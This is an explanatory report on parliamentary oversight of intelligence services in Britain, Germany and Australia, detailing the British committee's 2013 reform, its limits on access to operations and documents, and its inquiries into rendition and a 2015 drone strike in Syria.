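# Single Intelligence Oversight Committees in Britain, Germany and Australia, and What They Suggest for Secret AI Programs

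## What is a single intelligence oversight committee, and why do parliaments create one?

Intelligence oversight is the scrutiny of a country's secret services by people outside them. Britain, Germany and Australia each give most of parliament's share of that work to one small committee created by an act of parliament. Britain has the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (ISC), Germany the Parliamentary Control Panel (Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, or PKGr) and Australia the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS). Each works alongside other overseers. Barker, Petrie and colleagues (2017), researchers at four national parliaments, compared Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States and found that each had some mixture of parliamentary, judicial and independent oversight, in addition to control by ministers.

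Parliaments create these committees because secrecy makes it hard to oversee intelligence agencies in the usual way. In most fields, ministers answer questions in public, departments publish figures, and the opposition and the press compare the answers with what they can find out for themselves. Little of this works for intelligence, because an agency that published its informants, targets and methods would soon lose them. As a result, most members of parliament vote money for the agencies without knowing what it buys, and pass surveillance laws without seeing how the agencies use them, even though the ministers in charge still answer to those members.

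The usual solution is to give a few members of parliament access to secret information. They read classified papers, question the heads of the agencies in private and report back without revealing secrets. The rest of parliament relies on their judgement. In 2021, the chair of Canada's equivalent committee said its members act as "a proxy group for Parliament and for Canadians" (openparliament.ca).

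In Germany, this reliance extends even to the Bundestag's Budget Committee, which has to trust a few of its own members to check the intelligence services' secret spending plans. Since 1986 this small group, the Vertrauensgremium or "trust panel", has approved the plans and monitored the services' spending during the year. The Budget Committee itself learns only the totals, according to *Parlamentarische Kontrollgremien* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), a chapter of the parliament's data handbook.

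The drawback is that outsiders rely on the committee's judgement but cannot check it. British members routinely see highly classified material, and the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament notes that section 1(1)(b) of the Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to them. A member who suspects that an agency has given a false answer cannot simply show the papers to a journalist. If the committee reports that all is well, voters cannot tell whether its investigation was thorough or credulous. Australia's committee reviews the agencies' administration and spending every year and publishes its reports, but Barker and colleagues point out that most submissions to these reviews are classified and the hearings are closed.

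Germany is slightly more open, because its panel questions the heads of the three federal services in public once a year. *Operieren in der Grauzone* (Leisegang, 2026) described the tenth such hearing, on 5 October 2026, as not especially critical, with the chiefs arguing for wider powers for three hours and meeting little contradiction. This is weak evidence about the closed sessions, since members may not use in public what they have learned in private, but the public has only the open session to judge by. All three chiefs also spoke of the great opportunities that artificial intelligence offers their services, so parliaments may have to rely on a few members' assurances about secret AI programs too.

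### What there is to oversee

"Oversight" covers several jobs, and a committee's remit (the bodies and activities it may legally examine) can include only some of them.

*Policy* covers the aims and rules that the government sets for the agencies, such as when they may share information with a foreign state that mistreats prisoners. *Spending* covers whether the money went where parliament intended and bought anything useful. *Administration* covers how the organisation is run, including recruitment, vetting, buildings and computer systems. Overseeing these three areas is similar to what parliamentary committees do with any other department, except that the papers are secret.

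*Operations* are the particular things an agency does, such as recruiting an informant in an embassy or breaking into a foreign network. Operational oversight means examining them individually, either while they run or afterwards. *Legality* is a separate question from whether an operation was wise or successful. Judging it takes legal training and many hours reading files, which is one reason many countries leave it mainly to expert overseers such as inspectors-general and judicial commissioners. When a committee examines *new legislation*, such as a bill on surveillance powers, it works largely from a public text, though its members may know things about the use of existing powers that other legislators do not.

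The countries differ most on whether their committees can examine operations, which governments guard most closely. When Barker and colleagues wrote, New Zealand's committee examined policy, administration and spending. Australia's examined administration and spending, but the law expressly barred it from reviewing particular operations. Britain's could also examine operations, within limits. In Germany, the government must inform the panel about the services' general activities and events of particular importance, and the panel can demand reports on other events, according to the panel's official page, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium (PKGr)* (2025). Events of particular importance may well include operations.

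In practice the categories overlap. A committee limited to money and management can learn that an agency spent a large sum on a data-analysis system that arrived late, without learning whose data went into it or what the agency did with the results. It would then have trouble judging whether the money was well spent. Rules on sharing intelligence raise the same problem, because they may seem sound as written but fail when officers apply them. A narrow remit therefore weakens a committee even on the subjects it covers.

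### Committees by statute and committees by choice

A parliament can create a committee through its rules of procedure or a simple resolution, and can then reshape or abolish it just as easily. It can also write the committee into law. The Bundestag has both kinds. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Verzeichnis der Ausschüsse* lists a few committees that the constitution requires, including those for petitions and European Union affairs, and others that rest on statute, such as the Budget Committee. The Bundestag set up most of the rest by its own choice.

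The choice between internal rules and a statute matters more for intelligence than for, say, transport. A chamber's internal rules govern its own members, but a statute can also place duties on ministers and agencies, including a duty to hand over information. In July 2025, for example, Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament disputed remarks about its remit that Sir Ben Wallace, a former defence secretary, had made on BBC radio. The committee understood him to have said that Defence Intelligence, the defence ministry's intelligence organisation, dealt with it voluntarily. It replied that the Justice and Security Act 2013 gave it statutory oversight of that body, and that "there is nothing voluntary about it".

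A statute can also fix a committee's limits as firmly as its powers. If the committee finds those limits too tight, it must wait for the government and both chambers to change the law. The Australian Act sets out the committee's functions and then lists what it may not review. In 2017 there were eight such exclusions, including the agencies' sources and methods, information from a foreign government that had not agreed to its disclosure, and any activity that did not affect an Australian person.

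### One committee or several

Jurisdiction is *consolidated* when one committee has the main responsibility for overseeing all or most intelligence work, and *shared* when several committees each oversee part of it. In the US Congress, jurisdiction is shared among several committees, including a specialised intelligence committee in each chamber. Each committee has some limits on what it may examine, but Barker and colleagues judged that together they could inquire into all of the government's intelligence activities.

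A single committee limits how many people learn an intelligence agency's secrets. Each additional person adds to the risk of a leak, so a government will share more information if fewer people receive it. Members who deal only with intelligence also have time to learn a subject that few politicians know when they arrive. With only one committee to report to, an agency cannot give one account to the defence committee and another to the budget committee. The drawback is that if the single committee lacks the power, staff or curiosity to look into something, no other committee is likely to do so.

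None of the three countries has put all its intelligence oversight in one committee. The 2017 version of Germany's Control Panel Act (Deutscher Bundestag, 2009) stated that the panel's work did not affect the rights of the Bundestag and its other committees. A trust panel handles the secret budgets, and the G10 Commission, whose members the Control Panel appoints, decides whether the services may intercept particular people's post and telecommunications. In a November 2024 interview published by the Humanistische Union, a civil-liberties association, as *Wie steht es um die parlamentarische Kontrolle von Nachrichtendiensten*, the panel's then chair, Konstantin von Notz, also listed the Independent Control Council, the federal data protection commissioner and a panel for the customs service. He called the system relatively complicated and said the Control Panel coordinates it. In Australia,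 the domestic security service, ASIO, has routinely appeared before Senate committees that examine the budget. "Single" therefore means that one committee has the main responsibility, and Germany fits even that definition only loosely.

### How the three committees began

Germany's arrangement is the oldest. In 1956 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer created a group of trusted members of parliament, the Parlamentarisches Vertrauensmännergremium, through an informal understanding between the government and the parliamentary groups. Without a legal basis, such a group hears what the government chooses to tell it. A statute of 11 April 1978 set up a Parliamentary Control Commission, and a 1999 law gave it wider powers and its present name, as the Deutscher Bundestag handbook records. In 2009 the Bundestag rewrote the statute, and a constitutional amendment added the panel to the Basic Law as Article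 45d, so an ordinary majority can no longer abolish it.

In Australia, the push for a committee came from outside inquiries. Two royal commissions under Justice Robert Marsden Hope, in the 1970s and 1980s, did much to shape the system of oversight, and in 1988 parliament set up a joint committee for a single agency, ASIO. Barker and colleagues trace how the committee's coverage then grew. Each extension needed a change in the law. A 1995 inquiry into the overseas service, ASIS, recommended that the committee cover that agency too, but this happened only in 2002, under the Intelligence Services Act 2001, when the signals intelligence agency was also added. A review in 2004 led to the addition of three more bodies in 2005, when the committee took its present name.

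Britain was the last of the three countries to create its committee. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 established the ISC and put the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ on a statutory footing. The Justice and Security Act 2013 strengthened the committee's powers. Its remit now covers MI6, GCHQ, the domestic service MI5, military intelligence, the National Cyber Force and several coordinating offices in Whitehall. New Zealand has a committee much like Britain's, as does Canada, which created its own by an Act of 2017.

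### The basic facts

The Bundestag decides in each term how many seats the German panel has, and the number has ranged from eight to thirteen since 1990. In June 2025 the governing parties proposed nine (Deutscher Bundestag, *Einsetzung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes*, 2025). Leisegang reported that only six members were sitting in October 2026 because the candidates of the right-wing AfD and the Left party had failed to win the necessary majority.

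German law is also changing. On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed a broad reform of intelligence law by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions (Deutscher Bundestag, *Namentliche Abstimmungen*, 2026). At the first reading in September, Nina Warken, the minister in charge of the Chancellery, said the bill would strengthen parliamentary control, while Clara Bünger of the Left said the coalition was making oversight worse (Hausding, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, 2026). The German row describes the panel before the November vote.

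The list of Australian agencies is the one in force in December 2017. A review completed that June had already recommended adding four more, so the list may no longer be current.

| Committee | Founding law | Size | Chambers | Agencies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISC (Britain) | Intelligence Services Act 1994; reformed by the Justice and Security Act 2013 | 9 | House of Commons and House of Lords | MI5, MI6, GCHQ, Defence Intelligence, National Cyber Force, Joint Intelligence Organisation, National Security Secretariat, Homeland Security Group |
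| Control Panel (Germany) | Act of 11 April 1978; new Act and Article 45d of the Basic Law, 2009 | 9 seats, 6 filled (October 2026) | Bundestag only | Federal Intelligence Service (BND, foreign), Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV, domestic), Military Counter-Intelligence Service (MAD) |
| PJCIS (Australia) | Intelligence Services Act 2001; first committee 1988 | Not confirmed for 2026 | House of Representatives and Senate | In December 2017: ASIO (domestic security), ASIS (overseas), Australian Signals Directorate, Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation, Defence Intelligence Organisation, Office of National Assessments |

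## What did Britain's 2013 reform change?

For its first nineteen years, the British committee answered to the Prime Minister rather than to Parliament. Under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, the Prime Minister appointed all nine members after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and picked the chairman. John Major made Tom King chairman in December 1994, according to the John Major Archive's *PMQT Written Answers* (1994). The committee reported to the Prime Minister, who laid its annual reports before Parliament but could first cut anything that seemed likely to harm the agencies' work.

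Before the 2013 reform, the law let the committee examine the spending, administration and policy of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, but did not mention their operations. The committee had no legal right to report on operational matters, but it did report on a few, including the London bombings of 7 July 2005, as the government acknowledged in *Oversight of intelligence and security activities*, its explanatory notes to the 2013 Act.

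The schedule to the 1994 Act entitled *The Intelligence and Security Committee* (1994) also let the head of MI5, MI6 or GCHQ withhold "sensitive information" that he thought the committee should not have. This covered sources and methods, particular operations (past, current or planned) and material from a foreign government that had not agreed to its disclosure. The head of the agency under examination made the first decision, but a Secretary of State (a senior minister who runs a department) could overrule him in the public interest. Ministers could also refuse requests themselves, though not on grounds of national security alone. According to the government's explanatory notes, refusals of sensitive information were rare.

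### The rendition report and the missing documents

The Intelligence and Security Committee lost credibility because it based a report on incomplete files. *Rendition* (2007) dealt with American "renditions", the transfer of prisoners between countries outside normal legal procedures, and with what British agencies had known about them. In its press notice, the Intelligence and Security Committee (2007) said that MI5 and MI6 should have spotted the pattern of renditions sooner and worked more cautiously with the Americans. But it found no evidence that any British agency had been directly involved, as the news agency IRNA noted at the time in *US ignored rendition protests, says intelligence committee* (2007). Even the announcement came through the government, in an official news release that the Cabinet Office issued on the committee's behalf, *UK Agencies and Rendition* (2007).

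One case in the report was that of Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who lived in Britain. After his arrest in Pakistan in April 2002, he spent two years in secret detention, and he said his interrogators had tortured him in Pakistan and Morocco. The head of MI5 expressed regret that the service had not sought American assurances about his treatment. The committee thought the lapse understandable because MI5 had not known at the time what American custody might involve.

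In May 2008 Mohamed's lawyers went to court in London for documents that might help him fight American terrorism charges. The High Court, in *Mohamed, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2009), recalled its earlier finding that MI5 had helped the Americans interview Mohamed while knowing what they had reported about his detention and treatment. The case brought to light 42 secret documents in British files that the committee had never seen. The judges wrote that if it had, its report "could not have been made in such terms".

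The High Court heard evidence that the committee had not seen the documents because earlier searches had failed to find them. Jonathan Evans, then head of MI5, denied that his staff had withheld anything, according to Global Issues' *The Seven Paragraphs that Shook US-UK Ties* (2010). If that is right, nobody used a power of refusal. The committee had relied on the agencies to search their own files, and its members could not tell that the search was incomplete.

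The affair also cast doubt on the committee's earlier work. In its February 2010 ruling on the case, the Court of Appeal pointed out that MI5 had used a 2005 report by the committee to deny knowledge of ill-treatment. Index on Censorship, which published the passage, reported that the senior judge, Lord Neuberger, thought some MI5 officers had a "dubious record" on the subject. The committee had lent Parliament's authority to MI5's denials without the means to check them.

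### Part 1 of the Justice and Security Act

Parliament rewrote the rules three years later, in Part 1 of the Justice and Security Act 2013. Section 1 renames the body the Intelligence and Security Committee *of Parliament*. Each House now appoints its own members from the Prime Minister's nominees, and the members elect their chair. Only a vote of a member's own House can now remove that member, whereas the 1994 Act let the Prime Minister do so by naming a replacement.

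The rules that govern the other select committees of the Commons and Lords do not apply to this committee, although its new name makes it sound like an ordinary one. The government's explanatory notes call it "something of a hybrid". Its powers therefore come from the Act and from a memorandum of understanding (MOU) agreed between the committee and the Prime Minister.

Section 2 adds operations to the three subjects the committee could examine under the 1994 law. It also lets the committee oversee intelligence work outside the three agencies, but only activities listed in the MOU. Under section 3, the committee reports directly to Parliament. Section 4 contains definitions. Section 5, which is no longer in force, gave extra duties to a different overseer, the Intelligence Services Commissioner.

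The most important changes for an inquiry are in Schedule 1, which covers access to information. Agency heads can no longer refuse, on their own judgement, a committee request that falls within the rules. They must either supply the information or report that a Secretary of State has decided to withhold it. Unlike agency heads, a minister who refuses has to answer to Parliament for the decision.

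Some of the new working arrangements might have produced the 42 documents, though the change in who may refuse a request would not have helped, since on the official account no one had refused. The MOU, whose text is in the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2013–2014* (2014), lets the committee's staff work with the agencies to obtain material. It also lets the committee ask the government to confirm that what it has gathered is complete before relying on it. The committee also said it had gained access to "primary material", the agencies' own records rather than summaries written for it. But the agencies remain responsible for making relevant information available, and the Act does not give the committee a right to search their systems itself, so an honest but careless search by an agency could still mislead it.

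### Three routes into an operation

The word "operations" in section 2 suggests a broader power than the committee has. The committee may discuss operational work in general, but it can consider a particular operation only through one of three routes.

**Completed operations.** The committee may examine an operation if both it and the Prime Minister are satisfied that the operation is over and is "of significant national interest". Under the MOU, an operation is over when it has achieved its main objectives, or when there is no reasonable prospect of further attempts in the near future. It is of significant national interest if it raises wider issues or serious questions about an agency's conduct, competence, resources or policy. The National Security Adviser, a senior official, considers these conditions on the Prime Minister's behalf. The MOU leaves the final decision to the Prime Minister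 "in conjunction with the ISC". This wording obscures the fact that, under the Act, either of them can stop the inquiry by not being satisfied.

The Prime Minister may ask the committee to consider an operation, even one that is still running or of limited importance. David Cameron did so in 2013, when he asked it to look into what the agencies had known about the two men who murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in Woolwich. This became the committee's first inquiry under the new Act.

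An agency or department may volunteer information about any operation to the Intelligence and Security Committee. The committee can ask for this information, but nobody has to provide it, and the committee must confine itself to what it receives. This arrangement is useful for routine briefing, and by 2014 the agencies were sending the committee quarterly reports that included their operational work. It is a much weaker basis for an investigation, because the agency under suspicion chooses the evidence.

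The committee therefore cannot start an inquiry into a particular operation on its own initiative if the government objects. There is a reasonable case for keeping nine politicians away from an operation in progress, since a leak could get an agent killed and constant questions could distract the officers running it. That case is weaker once the operation has ended, but the committee still needs the Prime Minister's agreement.

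The MOU also acknowledges that it may be unclear when an operation has ended. Where two operations have closely linked aims, the committee may examine the completed one unless doing so would jeopardise the later one. A footnote covers the case where an agency runs its whole intelligence effort against a country for years under a single code word. The two sides agreed that the committee might examine some of these long-running "operations", because otherwise the label could keep much of an agency's work out of reach indefinitely.

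Mohamed's case would probably have met the conditions for a completed operation by 2009, because his secret detention had ended and the questions about MI5's conduct were clearly serious. But litigation was in progress, and under the MOU both sides must consider carefully whether an inquiry should go ahead during legal proceedings.

### What happens to a request for a document

Suppose the committee asks MI6 for its internal review of a failed attempt to recruit a foreign official. The request goes through these steps:

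1. The committee establishes whether the review concerns a particular operation. A request about general policy or spending would go straight to step 3.
2. As the review does concern one, the committee needs the Prime Minister's agreement that the operation is over and significant, or a request from the Prime Minister to examine it. Without either, MI6 has no duty to reply with the document and can only volunteer it.
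3. If the duty applies, the head of MI6 must supply the review or pass the question to a Secretary of State, in this case probably the Foreign Secretary. For a document held by a department, the duty falls on a minister named in the MOU.
4. The Secretary of State may refuse on either of two grounds, one concerning national security and the other based on what ministers would tell an ordinary select committee.
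5. If the answer is no, the government must inform the committee. Its chair may ask to discuss the decision with the minister, but Part 1 provides no appeal to a court, to Parliament or to an independent reviewer.

Oral evidence works in a similar way. A witness who thinks a minister might want to withhold an answer should tell the committee that they need further advice. The committee should then receive either the answer or the minister's refusal in writing, generally within fourteen days.

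The *national-security ground* has two parts, and the minister must be satisfied of both. First, the information must be "sensitive", which has nearly the same broad meaning as in 1994 but now also covers intelligence work in government departments and the armed forces. Second, the minister must consider that national security requires keeping the information *from the committee*. This is harder to justify than keeping it from the public, because the members are bound by the Official Secrets Act and the committee must store papers under the government's security rules.

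The same double test applies to the third-party rule, the practice of not passing on a foreign service's information without its consent. Lack of consent makes the information sensitive but does not by itself justify withholding it from the committee. In the Mohamed case, for example, the committee eventually received the 42 documents, while the Foreign Secretary was arguing before the High Court that publishing even a short summary of the American reports would put intelligence sharing at risk.

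### How guidance for officials became a ground for refusal

Under the *select-committee ground*, a Secretary of State may withhold information from the ISC if he or she would think it proper to withhold it from an ordinary departmental select committee of the House of Commons, for reasons not limited to national security. In deciding, the minister must "have regard to" government guidance on how civil servants give evidence to select committees.

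The guidance in question is known as the Osmotherly Rules. It is a Cabinet Office document, written by the government to tell its own officials how to deal with select committees. The 2005 edition, which was in use when the two sides agreed the MOU, listed several kinds of information that officials might decline to give:

- their personal views on policy options
- material that would take substantial research or excessive cost to produce
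- matters before the courts
- the papers of a previous government
- the conduct of particular individuals, where the questions seemed aimed at assigning blame.

An official who cites these rules to an ordinary select committee is citing his employer's instructions. Under the 2013 Act, a minister must take the same rules into account for a refusal to be legally valid. Once the minister refuses, the agency head no longer has a duty to supply the document. The government can also rewrite the rules without asking Parliament, which changes what future ministers must consider.

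If the committee wanted to know which MI6 officer had ignored a warning in the failed recruitment, a minister could cite the passage about individual blame. If the review dated from before a general election, the minister could cite the passage about a previous government's papers. Neither objection has much to do with protecting secrets. Parliament created this committee because ordinary ones cannot see secret material, but the Act uses the limits on an ordinary committee's access as a reason to limit this committee's access.

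This power has some limits. Ministers need only "have regard to" the guidance, so they can consult it and still release a document. Under the MOU, they should give particular weight to the committee's arrangements for keeping secrets. The MOU also notes that the committee has received papers of earlier governments and information about matters before the courts.

The 1994 Act already contained the select-committee comparison, but not the duty to consult the guidance. Under that Act, a minister could not withhold information on national security grounds alone, since that decision belonged to the agency heads. The 2013 reform gave this power to ministers instead, so it changed who could withhold information more than it changed the permitted reasons.

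### What the memorandum binds

Much of this system depends on the MOU. Some of its contents have legal force because the Act refers to them, but others do not. The committee may oversee intelligence work outside the three agencies only if the MOU lists it. The 2013 list covers strategic defence intelligence, offensive cyber work, and certain activities in the Cabinet Office and Home Office, but not general military operations. If an inquiry into a particular operation rests on the Prime Minister's agreement or request, it must be consistent with the MOU. Agency heads and ministers must also follow the MOU when they supply information.

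Other passages are closer to promises. The government says it will aim to reply to reports within 60 days, explain in advance if it will miss a deadline, and tell the committee beforehand about the appointment of agency heads. The Act allows the MOU to include such terms but provides no penalty for breaking them.

The MOU can change only if the Prime Minister and the committee both agree, so either can block an attempt to shrink or extend the committee's remit. In November 2012 the opposition peer Baroness Smith of Basildon proposed that both Houses should have to approve the document before it took effect (Parallel Parliament, *Justice and Security Bill*, 2012). The minister replied that an MOU was the best place for this level of detail (Parallel Parliament, *Justice and Security Bill Debate*, 2012). The Act as passed requires only that the committee publish the MOU and lay a copy before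 Parliament. Flexibility was a fair reason for this, since governments often reorganise their intelligence staff and a new statute takes time, but the arrangement left Parliament without a vote on the extent of its own committee's remit.

The MOU also gives the committee limited access to witnesses. It provides that the committee "may invite any Minister or senior official to give evidence", but gives no similar assurance about more junior staff, such as the analyst who wrote a report or the officer who was in the room. In the Mohamed case, the High Court heard an MI5 officer, "Witness B", partly in secret, and the committee later received the transcript. Under the MOU, the committee could ask for such a witness but could not count on getting one.

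The committee can invite witnesses and take evidence on oath, though the MOU describes oaths as being for exceptional cases. Part 1 of the 2013 Act gives it no power to summon witnesses or to punish those who mislead it. In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether it would legislate for both powers. Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, replied that the Act was designed to give the committee the access it needs, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026).

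### Who decides what the public may read

The committee now reports to Parliament, but it must send every report to the Prime Minister first. If the Prime Minister, after consulting the committee, considers that a passage would harm the work of the agencies or of the other bodies under oversight, the committee must remove it. This test is almost the same as in 1994. The published version must state whether anything has been removed.

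Most of the argument over redactions takes place before a report reaches the Prime Minister. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) describes how the agencies check the facts and then request redactions, explaining what damage each disclosure would do. If the committee rejects a request and the agency still expects serious damage, the head of the agency must argue the case in person. This gives the committee some leverage, because agency heads don't want to appear in person to defend trivial deletions. The committee marks each cut with asterisks so that readers can see where it was. The Prime Minister still has the final say, and the Act sets no deadline for that decision.

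The members also cannot bypass the Prime Minister by releasing information themselves. They may publish what they have received in private only through a report, and may not give it to anyone they think might publish it. Exceptions include information that is already lawfully public and information that the Prime Minister agrees would do no harm if released. The committee can also write a secret report to the Prime Minister, but this is of little use if the Prime Minister's own decisions are the problem.

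The Mohamed case had already exposed this weakness. The High Court was confident that the committee, which had the 42 documents, could investigate thoroughly and hold the agencies to account. But the judges recognised that the committee could not publish the American reports about Mohamed's treatment if the Prime Minister objected. Miliband (2010), then Foreign Secretary, later told the Commons that the Court of Appeal had ordered the publication of the seven disputed paragraphs on his treatment, after an American court had disclosed related material.

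Part 2 of the *Justice and Security Act 2013* then closed the legal route that had uncovered the documents. Mohamed's lawyers had relied on a rule that lets a court order someone caught up in another party's wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose information about it. Section 17 bars courts from using that power to order disclosure of information that an intelligence service holds or has supplied. The government argued that allies would share less if British courts could release their secrets. The Act therefore strengthened the committee but also removed one of the few outside checks on whether the committee had seen everything.

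### Can an intelligence officer go to the committee?

An incomplete search is most likely to come to light if someone inside the agency knows what is missing and speaks up. Schedule 1 offers such a person some protection. Evidence given to the committee cannot be used in civil or disciplinary proceedings, or against the witness in a criminal trial, unless it was given in bad faith. According to the government's explanatory notes, the aim was to encourage witnesses to be "full and frank".

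This works well for an official whom the committee has invited, but it is much less clear how it applies to a junior officer who contacts the committee without permission. The protection covers "a person who is a witness before the ISC", and the Act does not define when someone becomes a witness. A letter to the chair may or may not count as evidence. The Act treats supplying information to the committee as a proper part of an agency's work when it is done through the agency head, but has no matching provision for an officer acting alone.

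That gap matters because section 1 of the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for serving and former intelligence officers to disclose intelligence information without lawful authority. The 2013 Act prevents a prosecutor from using the officer's testimony against him. It does not state that approaching the committee is lawful or rule out a case built on other evidence, such as a record of copied files. A court might read the protection generously, given its purpose, but an officer would have to risk his career and a prosecution without knowing whether it would.

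### What ministers promised

The new law came with several assurances. Ministers gave the House of Lords the one about the remit in July 2012, and the Intelligence and Security Committee still quotes it. The others are in the explanatory notes and the MOU.

| What the government said | What the Act secures |
|---|---|
| The committee should oversee "substantively all" of central government's intelligence and security activities. | Oversight of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, plus whatever the Prime Minister agrees to list in the MOU |
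| It would oversee operations "on a more regular basis" than its predecessor. | No access to a particular operation without the government's consent |
| Ministers would withhold sensitive information "sparingly" and use the select-committee ground "very rarely". | Two grounds for refusal, with no limit on how often ministers use them |
| The government would keep it "fully and promptly informed" of significant matters. | A duty to answer certain requests, but none to volunteer information |
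| The government would work with it to publish as much of each report as possible. | A statement that a report contains cuts, which the Prime Minister can impose |

These assurances had a practical effect. In its first year under the new rules, the committee received large amounts of primary material for the Woolwich inquiry, more than the old arrangements had given it any right to expect. But this access depends on ministers continuing to want the committee to succeed, and a later government can become less helpful without breaking the Act. The promise about the remit has proved the weakest, because intelligence work has moved into departments that the MOU does not list. According to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026), Jarvis said in April 2026 that the Cabinet Office was reviewing the MOU and that any change would need the agreement of both the committee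 and the Prime Minister.

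## What has the British committee achieved since 2013, and where was it blocked?

Since the 2013 reform, the ISC has secured changes to several surveillance laws and published findings on rendition that no earlier inquiry had reached. It has been much less successful at finding out why ministers or officers acted as they did in particular cases. The government withheld the evidence the committee most wanted for its inquiries into rendition and a drone strike in Syria. The committee's report on Russia was published sixteen months after it was finished.

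### The drone strike in Syria

On 21 August 2015 an RAF drone strike on a vehicle near Raqqa killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, and two other men, one of them British. Britain had never before used a drone to kill a terrorist suspect outside a military campaign it was taking part in. David Cameron told the Commons that the strike was an act of self-defence and had caused no civilian casualties.

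The committee wanted to examine the agencies' assessment of the threat from Khan, the intelligence behind it, and how ministers had used that intelligence in their decision. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017), Cameron replied that the strike was part of an ongoing operation against Khan's network and so fell outside the committee's normal remit. He used his power under the 2013 Act to ask for an inquiry anyway, but he also set its terms. He said the committee should concentrate on the threat Khan posed, and the agencies would give it an oral briefing and the written assessments from the time. He did not want, he said, to divert frontline staff from a current operation.

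The agencies supplied somewhat more than that. The committee received MI5's two formal assessments of Khan, from March and July 2015, and then obtained 25 of the intelligence reports on which MI5 had based them. But the National Security Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that handled the requests, refused to provide officials' submissions to ministers, including the central one, which went to the Foreign Secretary on 1 April 2015. It also refused to provide material on targeting procedures and the risk to bystanders. It said both lay outside the scope that Cameron had set.

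These refusals limited what the committee could conclude. The government's legal case required the threat to be imminent and grave enough to count as an armed attack, and the response to be necessary and proportionate. The committee had no doubt that Khan was very dangerous. Over nine months he and another British member of Islamic State, Junaid Hussain, had encouraged people around the world to carry out attacks and supplied bomb-making instructions and targets. The committee also accepted that there were few other ways to stop him while he stayed in Syria. But it could not assess how ministers had decided that his activities amounted to an armed attack. It could "only speculate" that ministers had judged the threat imminent because they feared a plot the agencies would fail to detect, more than any specific attack they knew of.

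The committee could not determine whether the strike was proportionate. That depended partly on who else was in the vehicle and what officials had known about them beforehand, and on these points the committee had only what the agencies chose to volunteer. In its press release, the Intelligence and Security Committee (2017) suggested that the Commons Defence Committee might take up the question, but warned that the government could withhold the intelligence from that committee because it was classified.

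The original documents proved useful because they showed a change in the assessments that the committee would probably have missed in a summary. In March 2015 the government's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre had advised that killing either Khan or Hussain alone would not significantly disrupt their attack planning. The July assessment dealt with the effect of killing Khan alone, and the committee could find no explanation for the change. (An American strike killed Hussain three days after Khan.)

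Officials assured the committee that the March assessment contained all the information in the April submission. The committee answered that it could not give Parliament an assurance about a document it had not seen. It did know what it had not been given, unlike in its 2007 rendition inquiry.

The timing of an election then weakened the published version. The committee finished its report on 16 December 2016, and the last requests for redactions arrived on 12 April 2017. Six days later Theresa May, who had succeeded Cameron, announced an early general election. The committee usually spends several weeks negotiating over redactions and substantially reduces their number. This time it had to accept them all to publish before Parliament dissolved. Asterisks replace most of the chronology of the decision, and readers cannot tell which cuts would have survived a challenge.

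### The rendition inquiry

In 2010 Cameron asked Sir Peter Gibson, a retired judge, to examine whether Britain was involved in the mistreatment of detainees after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Police investigations prevented Gibson from taking evidence, and in December 2013 the government asked the ISC to return to the subject of rendition and carry on from his preliminary findings. The committee agreed, on condition that it received everything Gibson had received and that the government provided staff.

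The Intelligence and Security Committee reviewed 30,000 original documents, requested another 10,000 and took 50 hours of oral evidence for *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018). Three former members of staff also came forward voluntarily. The committee sorted its findings into categories, and the definitions matter because the totals are easy to misquote.

| Number | What the committee counted |
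|---|---|
| 2 cases | British personnel were directly involved in mistreatment that others carried out |
| 13 incidents | British personnel appear to have witnessed others mistreating a detainee, in a way that must have caused alarm and should have led to action |
| 232 cases | British personnel appear to have gone on supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected mistreatment of the detainee, or in the committee's view should have suspected it |
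| 198 cases | British personnel received intelligence from detainees whom they knew others had mistreated, or whose treatment was unknown but should have aroused suspicion |
| 3 cases | MI5 or MI6 paid, or offered to pay, towards a rendition that others would carry out |
| 28 cases | The agencies suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations proposed by others |
| 22 cases | MI5 or MI6 provided intelligence that enabled a rendition |
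| 23 cases | MI5 or MI6 failed to take action to prevent a rendition |

These figures can't be added together, because one detainee's case may fall into several categories. They also don't mean that British officers tortured 232 people or carried out 28 renditions. The committee found no evidence that staff of the agencies or Defence Intelligence had physically mistreated detainees themselves. It called all its conclusions provisional because records were missing for part of the period and it had not heard from the officers concerned.

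Even so, the committee's 2018 findings differed sharply from the 2007 report, which had found no evidence of direct British involvement in rendition. In 2018 the committee described the payments as "simple outsourcing" of things that the agencies knew they were not allowed to do. The findings changed largely because the committee had access to original records. The 2013 Act deserves only part of the credit for that access, because the government had already gathered many of the records for Gibson.

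By July 2016 the committee had learned what it could from documents and from the current heads of the agencies, who had not been involved. It now wanted to question people who had been. It asked for 23 witnesses from MI6, a list it had already cut to the minimum, and planned to ask for a similar number from MI5. In September the government replied that the committee could not hear from officers who had been junior at the time.

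The committee appealed to May. In January 2017 she gave two reasons for restricting access:

- The legal protection for officers who gave evidence was uncertain. She therefore excluded anyone who was, or had been, subject to civil or criminal proceedings.
- A parliamentary committee should not request formal evidence from people who had been junior at the time, whatever rank they had reached since.

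Together these rules reduced the list to four. Even those four could not discuss details of the operations they had taken part in or fill gaps in the sequence of events, and the committee could not quote them.

The committee found the legal concern surprising because the 2013 Act protects witnesses. It argued that the government should amend the law if that protection was too weak. It also pointed out that many of the officers had since become senior, and that the Cabinet Secretary had offered it "other officials from the Agencies" when the inquiry began. The government relied on the MOU's reference to senior officials.

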